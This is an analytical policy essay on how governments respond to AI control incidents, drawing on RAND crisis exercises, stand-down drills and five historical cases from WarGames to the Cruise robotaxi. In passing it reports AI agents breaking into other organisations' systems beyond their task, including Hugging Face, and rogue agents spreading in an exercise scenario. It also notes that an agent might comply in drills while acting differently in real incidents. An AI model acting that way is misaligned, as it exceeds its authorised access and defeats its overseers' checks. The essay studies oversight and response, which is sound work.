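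Participants played the CIA, the State Department and other US agencies, as well as foreign governments, including China's. They had to decide whether to believe the intelligence, how to contain the danger and what response would be proportionate. One of them, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. The institute concluded that existing crisis procedures may not suit the speed and ambiguity of such threats. Its account leaves out how many people took part and what they decided, so it is hard to judge how strongly the exercise supports that conclusion.

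RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers. In the first round, a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

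Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One session had 11 officials and no analysts, while another had one official and 11 analysts.

In every session, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's help to lock down networks quickly. The players recognised that they could not mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. They wanted a private channel to Beijing for such a crisis, similar to the one the US and China announced in 2026.

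The players also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Stronger defences and advance planning are easy to justify, but isolating a data centre could harm patients if a hospital depended on it. Officials would need to know in advance which services each data centre supports.

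The players in the exercise wanted to shut down the most vulnerable machines and infrastructure, but they did not know which these were, whether the government could do it, or what the wider effects would be. They also wanted communications that the AI agents could not have compromised. Some thought the public should help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who co-wrote the exercise report, later judged that using these weapons was probably unviable.

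Attribution was also difficult in a scenario where no AI system was out of control. Another report in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series covers seven games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, about a Chinese campaign to exploit American anger over AI. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attacks apart quickly enough to respond. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication from federal agencies.

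### What role-play can and cannot show

An exercise with a few dozen people can reveal what decision-makers would ask for and which of their plans conflict. Attribution mattered to all four groups in the Robot Insurgency exercise despite their very different backgrounds, which is some evidence that it would matter to other decision-makers. An exercise can also reveal, before a real emergency, that nobody knows which systems to disconnect.

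But the designers had made the attacker's identity a mystery and listed it among the questions to discuss, so the players were likely to find it important. The designers also decided that officials would identify the attacker within a week, which means the exercise can't show how long that would really take. Because they invented the AI agents' abilities and behaviour, the results aren't evidence of how likely such an attack is or whether any countermeasure would stop it. Real officials would have more than two hours, and would face pressure from voters, companies and allies that a short role-play can't reproduce.

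Smith and colleagues plan further sessions in which some players may be able to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing these with the earlier sessions could show whether better attribution changes players' decisions, which would be more informative than asking them whether they want it.

In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) objects more broadly to catastrophe scenarios, arguing that people in cyber policy have used them for thirty years to present disaster as inevitable and that journalists treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. He was responding to the Axios report on AI companies' own scenario planning, which describes executives preparing for a political revolt after an AI disaster. Much of that effort goes into "racing to educate members of Congress". Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI says it does not treat its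 scenarios as inevitable.

Lawson's criticism applies well to anyone who cites an exercise as a forecast. It is less damaging to RAND's work, which presents the exercise as a way to find gaps in preparation. A government can reasonably prepare for an unlikely disaster, but it needs evidence beyond an exercise to decide how much to spend.

Some of that evidence could come from testing real agents. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are no longer doing anything. The organisation should test its agents as a team, since the July agents did things together that their developer had not expected of them separately. A drill can reveal a broken shutdown mechanism before anyone needs it. Passing a drill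 is weaker evidence than failing one, because an agent that recognises the drill might stop when told but behave differently in a real incident.

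## What did governments do after earlier computer and AI failures?

Audits, memos and regulators' orders record what officials did after earlier computer failures, while crisis exercises can only show what officials think they would do. Five cases between 1983 and 2023 are relevant to the incidents of 2026. Only the two from 2023 involved an AI system, and no machine evaded its operator in any of the five. In the first case, the government was responding to a fictional failure in a film.

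### *WarGames* and the NSA, 1983–87

At a White House meeting on 8 June 1983, President Ronald Reagan told cabinet members and members of Congress the plot of *WarGames*, a film he had recently seen in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity* takes its account of the meeting from a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan. According to Kaplan's *WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

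The film also depicts a loss of control. The computer keeps playing after the boy wants to stop, and it tries to launch real missiles. Its operators dare not unplug it, because the missile silos are set to fire if it goes silent, on the assumption that an enemy has struck. Reagan's officials took up the break-in, which they could check, and the resulting policy aimed to keep intruders out of computers.

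In September 1984, fifteen months after his question, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), made the director of the NSA the "National Manager" for the security of government telecommunications and computers. The director could examine government systems for weaknesses and approve security standards, and the NSA would supply the secretariat for the committee that wrote the detailed rules. The directive covered classified systems and "sensitive, but unclassified" government information whose loss could harm national security. It also required the government to encourage companies to protect their own sensitive information and to advise them on how to do so.

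The directive barred the NSA from monitoring a department's systems without telling the department's head, and from examining its facilities without the head's approval. Even so, an intelligence agency now had a say in how civilian departments protected ordinary records.

In a talk at West Point, Kaplan traced the directive to Reagan's question, according to the Modern War Institute. The film probably sped up the policy more than it created it. NSDD-145 replaced a Carter administration directive on telecommunications security and continued some of its work. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), which looks like an early draft of NSDD-145, has a catalogue date of 1 September 1983, less than three months after the meeting.

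The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called the directive a positive step in testimony summarised in GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985). The directive ran into serious trouble when officials tried to define "sensitive". In October 1986 the Systems Security Steering Group, the cabinet-level committee overseeing the directive, issued its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*. Its definition covered economic, financial, agricultural and law-enforcement information, which could describe much of what a government holds. Officials also visited commercial database companies to discuss what foreigners were learning from their databases, and librarians and civil-liberties groups objected. The White House withdrew the policy in March 1987.

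Congress then reversed much of NSDD-145 with the Computer Security Act, which it passed in December 1987 and Reagan signed in January 1988. The act made the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed NIST, responsible for security standards on unclassified federal computers, with technical advice from the NSA. GAO's *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), written while the bill was before Congress, found that the directive already addressed much of the bill's purpose, so the argument was mainly about who should do the work.

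In July 1990 a new directive from the first President Bush limited the NSA's management role to national security systems. Hansche's *Committee on National Security Systems* describes the directive's committee. The division between NIST and the NSA has lasted, though the line between them has often been disputed. For example, the two agencies now run separate centres for voluntary reports of control incidents.

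### The Morris worm, 1988

The Computer Security Act was ten months old when Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the internet at about 5 pm on 2 November 1988. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without help. The internet then connected some 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, laboratories and military sites.

*The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), by Eugene Spafford, a Purdue computer scientist who helped fight the worm, explains how it worked. The worm guessed passwords, exploited flaws in two common programs and used connections between machines that didn't require a password. Most copies checked whether another copy was already on the machine, but one in seven skipped the check and never quit. Copies piled up until computers slowed down or crashed. The worm had no code to damage files or to stop itself from spreading.

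The first warnings were slow to reach people. Morris phoned a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous message at 3.34 am with three brief instructions for stopping the worm. The message took more than 24 hours to get through because the worm had overloaded so many machines. Many sites had also disconnected themselves, which protected them but cut them off from news of the fixes.

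Some parts of the government heard about the worm much sooner than others. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory learned of it at 9 pm on the first evening, and the military network's monitoring centre and the Department of Energy's headquarters heard between 5 and 6 am. The NSA's National Computer Security Center heard at 6.45 am, when the astronomer Clifford Stoll called. At about 10 am the Department of Energy advised its sites on the research network to disconnect. At 11.30 am, more than 18 hours after the release, the Defense Communications Agency cut the mail links between the military's unclassified network and the research network. It restored them the next morning. The agency's own monitoring had not identified the attack, because the worm's traffic looked like routine activity. Australian and Canadian officials faced much the same problem with AI agents in 2026.

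University programmers did most of the repair work after the Morris worm spread in November 1988. A group at Berkeley published a first fix before 6 am on 3 November, and most sites had removed the worm by the following evening. On 8 November the National Computer Security Center gathered more than 75 researchers and administrators to review the incident. Its *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) acknowledges that an "old boy network" of computer scientists, not government staff, had analysed and eradicated the worm. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, had received conflicting fixes and had no specialist on site who could tell which to trust.

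#### Should researchers share the code?

By then several groups had decompiled the worm, turning its machine code back into something a programmer could read. The Center asked Purdue to remove its partly decompiled copies from a file that outsiders could reach. Purdue agreed, though it didn't think the material dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Purdue Agrees to Withhold Details of 'Virus' Program*. Spafford told the newspaper he shared the worry that somebody might use the code to build a worse worm. But he also thought managers of affected computers had a valid reason to want the code, since they could use it to check that the worm had done no hidden damage and that they had closed every hole. He called secrecy "a losing battle" because hundreds of copies of the worm were already out. By early December at least eleven decompiled versions existed.

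Events that winter gave some support to both sides of the argument over secrecy. In October 1988, before the worm, Berkeley had sent out a fix for a different flaw, in a file-transfer program. In November and December intruders used that flaw to enter Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the research organisation Mitre, through machines that still lacked the fix. Publishing a fix tells attackers where to look. But more secrecy would not have helped Livermore, which was still exposed partly because the supplier of some of its computers had not provided a fix and its staff had no source code from which to write their own.

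Morris's father was the Center's chief scientist. On 4 November, press staff at the Department of Defense (1988) warned the defence secretary that the New York Times was about to identify the culprit as the son of a Center employee. There is no evidence that this family connection influenced the Center's request to Purdue, and the Center's reasons were plausible. But the connection would have been a good reason to let somebody else decide what to withhold.

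#### A response team with no authority

In mid-November, less than two weeks after the attack, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). It began as five people at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, with more than 100 specialists on call. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) states that CERT had no authority. It could coordinate and recommend, and its staff knew they would have to earn the trust of the people they advised.

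The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) proposed a national centre under the NSA and NIST, open 24 hours a day, with access to senior decision-makers if necessary. The department treated CERT as a prototype for this centre, which would collect reports, confirm that fixes were genuine and be the only contact for the press. The press proposal came from the post-mortem, where nearly every site complained of time lost to reporters. It might have reduced confusion, but it would also have given control of public information about an attack to agencies whose own networks were among those affected.

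The GAO audit, published in June 1989, found that during the attack people had not known whom to tell and had no plan to follow. It also showed that the public figures were unreliable. The press reported about 6,000 infected computers. That number seems to have come from taking an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and applying the same share to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 computers were infected, at a cost of $100,000 to $10 million. Nobody was responsible for counting, and the same gap makes it hard to say how many control incidents occur today.

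GAO recommended that the president's science adviser form a group of the agencies that funded research networks, to serve as a "focal point" for internet security. The group would make policy as well as respond to emergencies. CERT outlasted the broader plans and still exists as the CERT Coordination Center. Many countries copied the model, and in 1990 such teams formed the international association that now maintains the Traffic Light Protocol.

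Prosecuting Morris was difficult because no federal law mentioned worms or viruses. GAO doubted whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 covered a program that only slowed computers down. A jury convicted him under that act anyway in January 1990, and the judge sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. An appeals court upheld the verdict. The courts decided that a person who meant to enter other computers could be guilty without meaning to harm them. That reasoning would be little help in prosecuting a developer whose AI agent broke into computers without being told to, because the developer would not have intended the access.

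### WannaCry in the English health service, 2017

Spafford complained in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that people were still debating the same problems fifteen years after the worm. Fourteen years later, a worm again spread through machines that their owners could have repaired. On 12 May 2017, WannaCry, which locked a computer's files and demanded a ransom, reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

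The National Audit Office, which scrutinises British public spending, investigated how the WannaCry attack affected England's National Health Service (NHS). In *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017, later revised), it reported that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and related services) and infected 595 general practices. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the total was more than 19,000. Patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency treatment.

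NHS England recognised the emergency quickly, declaring a major incident at 4 pm on the first day, but organising the response was harder. The Department of Health had a plan for who should do what in a cyber attack, but had never tested it with local organisations, and it was not immediately clear who was in charge. Hospitals reported the attack to the police, to NHS England or to NHS Digital, which ran the service's national computer systems. Some had lost their email or switched it off as a precaution, so staff used telephones and WhatsApp, as people had used telephones and fax machines for the same reason in 1988.

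Luck then played a large part in containing WannaCry. That evening Marcus Hutchins, a young British security researcher, noticed that the program tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and he registered it. The address turned out to be a kill switch, because new copies of the program shut themselves down if they got an answer from it. No government had found the switch, and a slightly different program would not have had one. The auditors thought the disruption could have been worse if Hutchins had not activated it.

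#### The NSA's flaw and the hospitals' neglect

WannaCry spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had written a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit. The Washington Post reported that the agency had used the tool for more than five years before it told Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool, and within another month WannaCry's makers had built it into their program.

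Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, blamed governments that hoard such flaws, and compared the theft to someone stealing missiles from the US military. The auditors gave more weight to neglect. NHS Digital had sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install Microsoft's patch. Every infected organisation had computers that were unpatched or too old for routine support. The health department had no formal way of checking whether organisations had followed its advice. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

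Both explanations are correct but incomplete. A hospital that installed the repair in March was safe from this flaw, whatever the NSA had done earlier. But if the agency had reported the flaw years before, fewer machines would have lacked the repair by 2017. The case suggests that a government can't count on keeping a flaw secret until it chooses to reveal it. Within a week of the attack, two U.S. senators introduced a bill to write into law the government's process for deciding which flaws to reveal, but Congress didn't pass it.

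Working out who was responsible took much longer than repairing the computers. A British minister pointed to North Korea in October, and the British and American governments formally blamed it in December, seven months after the attack. North Korea denied responsibility. Hospitals could restore their machines without knowing who had attacked them, which suggests that much of the defence against a runaway AI agent could also begin before anyone has identified it.

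The NHS gained better central monitoring and a national deal to replace old versions of Windows. From May 2018, new regulations let the health secretary demand information from large health organisations and fine them over poor cyber security. The regulations implemented a 2016 European directive, so they were coming anyway, but the attack made them more urgent.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT, 2023

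The first national order to interrupt ChatGPT came from a privacy regulator. On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed payment details of a small share of subscribers. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority's president issued the order alone, under a rule for urgent cases.

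The order mentioned the leak, but was mainly about how OpenAI ran the service. It said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, and had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It also said that ChatGPT could give false information about people, and that nothing prevented children under 13 from using it. OpenAI had 20 days to respond and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

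OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March, the day the order became public, but denied that it had broken the law. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the decision disproportionate. His criticism was partly fair, since many websites have leaked more data than ChatGPT did and stayed open. The authority's better argument was that ChatGPT had over 100 million users by most estimates and was growing very fast, so an ordinary investigation would have ended long after its practices had become normal.

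Some people in Italy also got round the ChatGPT block. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe, using public records of their work on the software site GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while web searches and traffic suggested that more Italians were using tools to disguise their location. Output may have fallen because the programmers relied on ChatGPT, and recovered because they quickly got round the block. A block like this does little to protect people who don't want the protection, though it can still put pressure on a company.

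On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do to get the order lifted, mostly by the end of the month. The company had to explain to users and non-users how it used data, and give both groups a way to object to training on their data. It could no longer claim that its contract with users justified the training. It had to correct false personal information on request, or delete it if correction was technically impossible. It also had to start asking users their age immediately and, by the end of May, produce a plan for verifying it.

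ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block began. OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice and an objection form that people across Europe could use. It offered to delete false information, which it said it could not reliably correct. Italian users had to click a button to confirm that they were at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent, but a younger child could click it too. The authority welcomed the changes and continued its investigation.

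Some of the terms reached well beyond Italy, and European regulators set up a task force on ChatGPT in April 2023. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and the company challenged the fine in court. In January 2025 the Garante issued the same kind of urgent order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. It now has less scope to use such orders against OpenAI. Italy could act alone in 2023 because OpenAI had no establishment in the European Union, but since early 2024 the company's Irish subsidiary has made Ireland's regulator the lead authority. Other regulators can still take temporary measures in an emergency.

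### The Cruise robotaxi, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over to the kerb, as its designers intended after a minor collision. It dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to roughly 7 miles an hour, and she was severely injured.

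Officials began asking questions the next day. Cruise staff showed them video of the crash in a series of meetings but did not mention that the car had dragged the woman. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself". But poor internet connections had interrupted or hidden parts of it in several meetings. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise also gave journalists an account that left out the dragging, and did not correct it later.

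California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said it had seen the video only up to the first stop. It learned of the dragging from another agency and got the full video on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the whole video on 3 October. The lawyers found that the company had probably tried to play it in full, and they did not find that its leaders had set out to deceive regulators. They blamed bad judgement, poor coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. This may clear the staff of plotting, but the company could still have told officials about the dragging in a single sentence.

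On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later Cruise halted driverless operations across the country, which the DMV could not have ordered. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned in November.

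Federal penalties for the incomplete account came much later. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the US road safety regulator $1.5 million because its first written reports to the agency had also omitted the dragging. In November it admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and accepted a $500,000 fine in return for a deferred prosecution. The suspension cost far more than these penalties. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and in December 2024 it stopped funding the robotaxi business. Cruise had still not regained its driverless permits in California.

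The crash came less than two months after California had allowed Cruise to charge for rides around the clock, despite objections from San Francisco officials. Cruise's cars had already obstructed fire engines, and this record may have made the DMV more willing to act. The sanction applied only to Cruise, and its competitor Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand.

### Speed, secrecy and authority compared

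| Case | First official action | What somebody kept back | Who gained authority | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames*, 1983 | Answer to the president in a week; directive after 15 months | Parts of the directive | The NSA, until Congress gave its role on unclassified systems to NIST | The division between NIST and the NSA |
| Morris worm, 1988 | Energy department's advice to disconnect after about 17 hours; military network cut off after about 18 | The worm's code, with little success | Nobody; CERT could only advise | CERT |
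| WannaCry, 2017 | Major incident declared the same afternoon | The Windows flaw, reportedly for more than five years | The health secretary, under rules already planned | The new rules and central monitoring |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Order after 10 days | Little; the regulator published its order and terms | Nobody; the regulator had the power already | OpenAI's privacy changes; the block ended after four weeks |
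| Cruise, 2023 | Questions the next day; permits suspended after 22 days | The dragging, for up to 11 days from the DMV | Nobody; the DMV had the power already | The suspension, until the business closed |

The regulators that formally stopped a product fastest already had the power to do so. The Garante could limit data processing and the DMV could suspend a permit, so neither had to find a new legal basis during a crisis. No US agency issues permits for training or testing AI agents. When the Commerce Department wanted to stop two Anthropic models in June 2026, it had to stretch export law.

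The largest new grant of authority, to the NSA in 1984, lasted little more than three years in its original form, while CERT, which had no power to give orders, still operates. Five cases chosen because they are well known can't establish a rule, but one plausible explanation for the contrast is that civilian agencies and companies had reason to fear what the NSA might do with their information, while CERT had to be useful because it couldn't force anyone to call.

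Secrecy worked best as a delay. Officials could hold back the worm's code for a few weeks at most, and the NSA lost control of its Windows tool to thieves. Cruise probably hurt itself more by leaving the dragging out of its account than the crash alone would have. A short delay can still help. Microsoft had a month to distribute its fix before the attack tool became public.

### Where the comparison with a control incident fails

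The response to *WarGames* resembles the events of 2026 only in its politics. A president took a scenario seriously before it had happened, and officials used the president's concern to widen an agency's role. There was no incident to investigate, so nobody could check the new powers against an actual failure.

The Morris worm is a better guide to containment. Within hours it had spread beyond its author's reach, and disconnecting a site from the network also cut off the people trying to help. But the worm followed fixed instructions. Morris had programmed even its attempts to hide, which were aimed at the owners of the infected machines. Once programmers closed the security holes it used, the worm could no longer spread, whereas an AI agent can look for another hole.

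The people who released WannaCry wanted it to spread and lock computers, so it was not a control incident under the October 2026 definition. But on the first day, a hospital would notice little difference between such an attack and a control incident. In both cases, it would need to know whom to call, which machines to disconnect and how to reach other hospitals without email.

Italy's order against ChatGPT in March 2023 shows that a single regulator could make an American developer withdraw a product within a day and change it within a month. But ChatGPT hadn't acted against anyone's computer, and the order doesn't show that the regulator could stop an agent that did, because an agent can enter an Italian server without having any customers in Italy.

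Cruise is the closest precedent of the five. The car made a harmful manoeuvre that no person had ordered at that moment, and the developer held nearly all the evidence. But the car had misread the crash and was following a rule its designers had given it, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead. The taxi was also a single car in a known place, so firefighters could reach it and free the woman with heavy rescue equipment.

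## Why do officials act too late, or too hard?

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch off two models within hours because of a reported jailbreak. That summer, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, but by mid-November the same administration still did not require developers to report such incidents. The two dangers don't seem different enough to explain such different responses.

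Long before AI agents existed, political scientists were studying why governments misjudge crises. Four of their accounts are useful here, covering the work leaders must do in a crisis, the fear of blame, sudden events that make new laws possible, and responses out of proportion to the problem.

### The tasks of crisis leadership

*The Crisis Approach* (Boin and 't Hart, 2007) defines a crisis as a serious threat to a society's basic structures or values, combined with time pressure and great uncertainty. Leaders have to make vital decisions before they know what is going on.

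*The Politics of Crisis Management* (Boin, 't Hart, Stern and colleagues, 2016) divides leaders' work in a crisis into five tasks. Leaders must work out what is happening ("sense making"), make decisions and coordinate the people who carry them out, and give the public a convincing account of events ("meaning making"). Later they must end the crisis by answering for what they did, and learn from it. *The Crisis Approach*, a related chapter by Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers, lists early detection as a separate challenge.

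On this account, governments are often late because the warnings are scattered across offices. Each office sees only a piece that looks routine, and nobody puts the pieces together. Meaning making, or explaining the crisis to the public, matters because leaders who offer no explanation will soon have to respond to other people's.

The evidence is mostly case studies of disasters, attacks and other emergencies. These are good at showing how a response went wrong, but researchers tend to choose famous events, so they see fewer of the warnings that officials handled well. A missed warning also always looks clearer afterwards. The account implies that the first officials to hear of an AI incident will mistake it for a kind of problem they already know, and that senior leaders will hear late and then have to speak before the facts are known.

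### The fear of blame

Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Weaver calls this negativity bias. Politicians therefore try to keep awkward issues off the agenda, pass the decision to somebody else, find a scapegoat, or switch to the popular side once they can see which it is.

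In *The Blame Game*, Hood (2011) sorts such behaviour into three kinds of strategy:

- *Presentational* strategies change how people see the event, for example by winning the argument, changing the subject or keeping a low profile.
- *Agency* strategies change who is responsible, usually by delegating the task.
- *Policy* strategies change what the organisation does, so that its procedures leave it with less to answer for.

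Hood doesn't think all of this is bad. A quarrel over blame can establish who was responsible for what.

The evidence for negativity bias is stronger in psychology than in studies of voting. Voters have punished governments for cutting welfare benefits, but have rewarded them about as much for expanding benefits. The presentational methods also may not work well. After serious failures in school-leaving exams in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002, ministers' efforts at presentation did not clearly reduce the blame they received in the press. In survey experiments, people thought better of a leader who accepted responsibility after a crisis than of one who blamed others. But politicians may act on their fear of blame even if it is exaggerated.

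If Weaver and Hood are right, officials will leave an AI incident to the developer for as long as the developer can take the blame. Once the public learns of the incident, officials will criticise the company and announce a review. They may have mixed feelings about mandatory reporting, because an official who has received a report can later be asked why nothing happened.

### Events that open a chance for new law

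For a 1984 book on why some ideas suddenly become law after years of neglect, the American political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government about health and transport policy. He described three largely separate "streams". Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises them as recognising a problem, developing workable proposals, and the political environment, which includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. A new law has its best chance when all three come together, and that chance may not last long. People who already have a proposal can then present it as a solution to the problem getting attention.

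A disaster, which Kingdon called a focusing event, can start this process. Birkland adds that such events give advocates better material for their arguments. His *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Public anger over the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over laws on oil spills. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. Birkland attributes this to the accident's intangible effects and to an already polarised debate about nuclear power.

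Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, finds that most focusing events change which issues dominate a field. Some groups then try to widen the issue while others try to contain it. His definition of a focusing event requires that policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time, so insiders have no head start.

After an AI incident with visible victims, legislators would probably pass a law that somebody had already drafted. If the incident damaged only servers, they would probably hold hearings and introduce bills, but would be less likely to pass one.

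### Overreaction and underreaction

Maor's *Policy overreaction* (2012) concerns policies that impose excessive burdens on society. It describes four kinds of overreaction, depending on whether the event behind the policy is good or bad news and whether policymakers overestimate it or judge it accurately. A government can overreact to a technological success by spending too much on it, or choose an excessive policy even when its information is correct. Underreaction means responding to a growing risk slowly, weakly or not at all.

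Maor (2021), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that leaders sometimes act too late or too hard on purpose, mostly when they are vulnerable to voters. Such a leader may want to look decisive, or may calculate that doing little is safer. After an AI incident, the strength of the response will probably depend more on the leader's political position than on the harm done.

Maor's work classifies and illustrates governments' misjudgments but does not measure how often they occur. It is hard to call a policy excessive without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Much of this behaviour is also arguably proportionate to the politician's own risks, though not to the public's.

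### An illustrative shutdown decision

A small calculation with invented figures shows how one official can act too slowly and another too quickly without either being irrational.

Suppose an AI agent may be about to cause a disaster costing $10 billion, and a shutdown that would prevent it costs $0.2 billion. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real. If it is not, the shutdown wastes *F*, which is $0.2 billion. If it is, failing to act loses $10 billion but saves the price of the shutdown, so the net loss *M* is $9.8 billion. Shutting down is worth it if

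*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Here the threshold is 0.2 / 10, or 2 per cent. We can replace the dollars with the blame an official expects to receive, in any unit.

| Who decides | *F* | *M* | Shuts down when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone counting society's losses | $0.2 billion | $9.8 billion | 2 per cent |
| An official counting blame | 1 | 9 | 10 per cent |
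| An official who expects the company to take the blame for a disaster | 1 | 1 | 50 per cent |
| An official whom a disaster would ruin and whom few would criticise for a shutdown | 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.5 per cent |

At a 5 per cent chance of disaster, society's expected loss from doing nothing is $490 million, compared with $190 million from a needless shutdown. The two officials in the middle rows would still wait. The last official would act even at 1 per cent, where the expected cost of a needless shutdown is about twice the expected benefit of shutting down.

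Nobody can calculate *p* this precisely during an incident, so the formula is more useful for understanding incentives than for deciding what to do. It also shows why small measures need little evidence. If pausing one test costs $100,000 and a break-in would cost a net $9.9 million, the threshold for *p* is 1 per cent. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff could have had good reason to pause ExploitGym without being sure that anything was wrong.

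### Delay when the system may be spreading

Officials can usually also wait for better evidence. Suppose *p* is 5 per cent and one more day of investigation would settle the question. If the agent is confined to one machine, they should wait, because they will avoid a needless shutdown 95 times in 100 and can still stop the agent the other five times. Waiting cuts their expected cost from $200 million to $10 million.

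If the agent may be spreading, a shutdown ordered tomorrow might not work. Let *q* be the chance that the day's delay makes the shutdown fail. Waiting still saves an expected $190 million, but it adds an expected loss of *p* × *q* × $10 billion, or *q* × $500 million. Officials should therefore act immediately if *q* is above 38 per cent, even though the danger is probably not real.

Delay can also make the response more expensive. Stopping one company's test might be enough on the first day, but a week later officials might have to disconnect many data centres. If the shutdown now costs $2 billion and the disaster would still cost $10 billion, *F* is 2, *M* is 8 and the threshold is 20 per cent, so an official who waited to be more certain now needs a probability ten times higher to justify acting.

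An official worried about blame has another reason to wait, because an extra day of investigation looks careful and would look negligent only if a disaster followed. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule deals with this by making a pause the default.

### Testing the accounts on 2026

Australia's slow start fits the crisis-leadership account best. Staff at Services Australia treated an email about an intrusion as a bug report, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Fear of blame explains the delay less well. The agency could be blamed for an insecure server, but ministers would have lost little by criticising the foreign company early.

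Blame explains more of the later events, including the worry in Canberra that OpenAI would announce the breach first. Ministers said much more about OpenAI's delay than about their own, and they set up a task force. But Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, also tabled the papers that revealed the government's delay. The October hearing also covered more than blame. Pearlman reports that Andrew Hastie, an opposition MP, asked OpenAI's Jason Kwon for a 60-second pitch on what AI could do for Australian parents and workers.

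In Washington, the voluntary accord looks like one of Hood's agency strategies. Company boards and outside auditors do the checking, so they would be the first to face questions after a failure. Officials are therefore close to the third row of the table and have little personal reason to act until they are fairly sure. Trump's "hoax" remarks resemble Weaver's tactic of keeping an issue off the agenda, although he may have believed what he said. Weaver's account is less useful for explaining Senator Hawley or Representative Casar, because they did not run the agencies involved and could gain attention by assigning blame.

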